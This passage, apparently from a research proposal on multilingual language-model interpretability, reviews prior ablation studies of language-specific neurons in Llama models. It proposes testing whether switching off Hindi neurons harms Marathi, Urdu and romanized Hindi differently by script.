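Parts of this experiment already exist. Verma and colleagues have the neuron sets, the romanized text and the Marathi text, but their ablations of the Llama models cover only English, Hindi, French and Chinese, each in its ordinary script. Gurgurov and colleagues intervened on text in both scripts, but they changed attention heads rather than language-labelled neurons. Mondal and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons for a sample of ten languages, including Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, and charted the change in perplexity for every pair of languages. They don't analyse these charts by script. Comparing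 the harm to Marathi and Urdu when the Hindi neurons are off would be a first step. To complete the test, they would have to run the same ablation on romanized Hindi and record the harm separately for each token.
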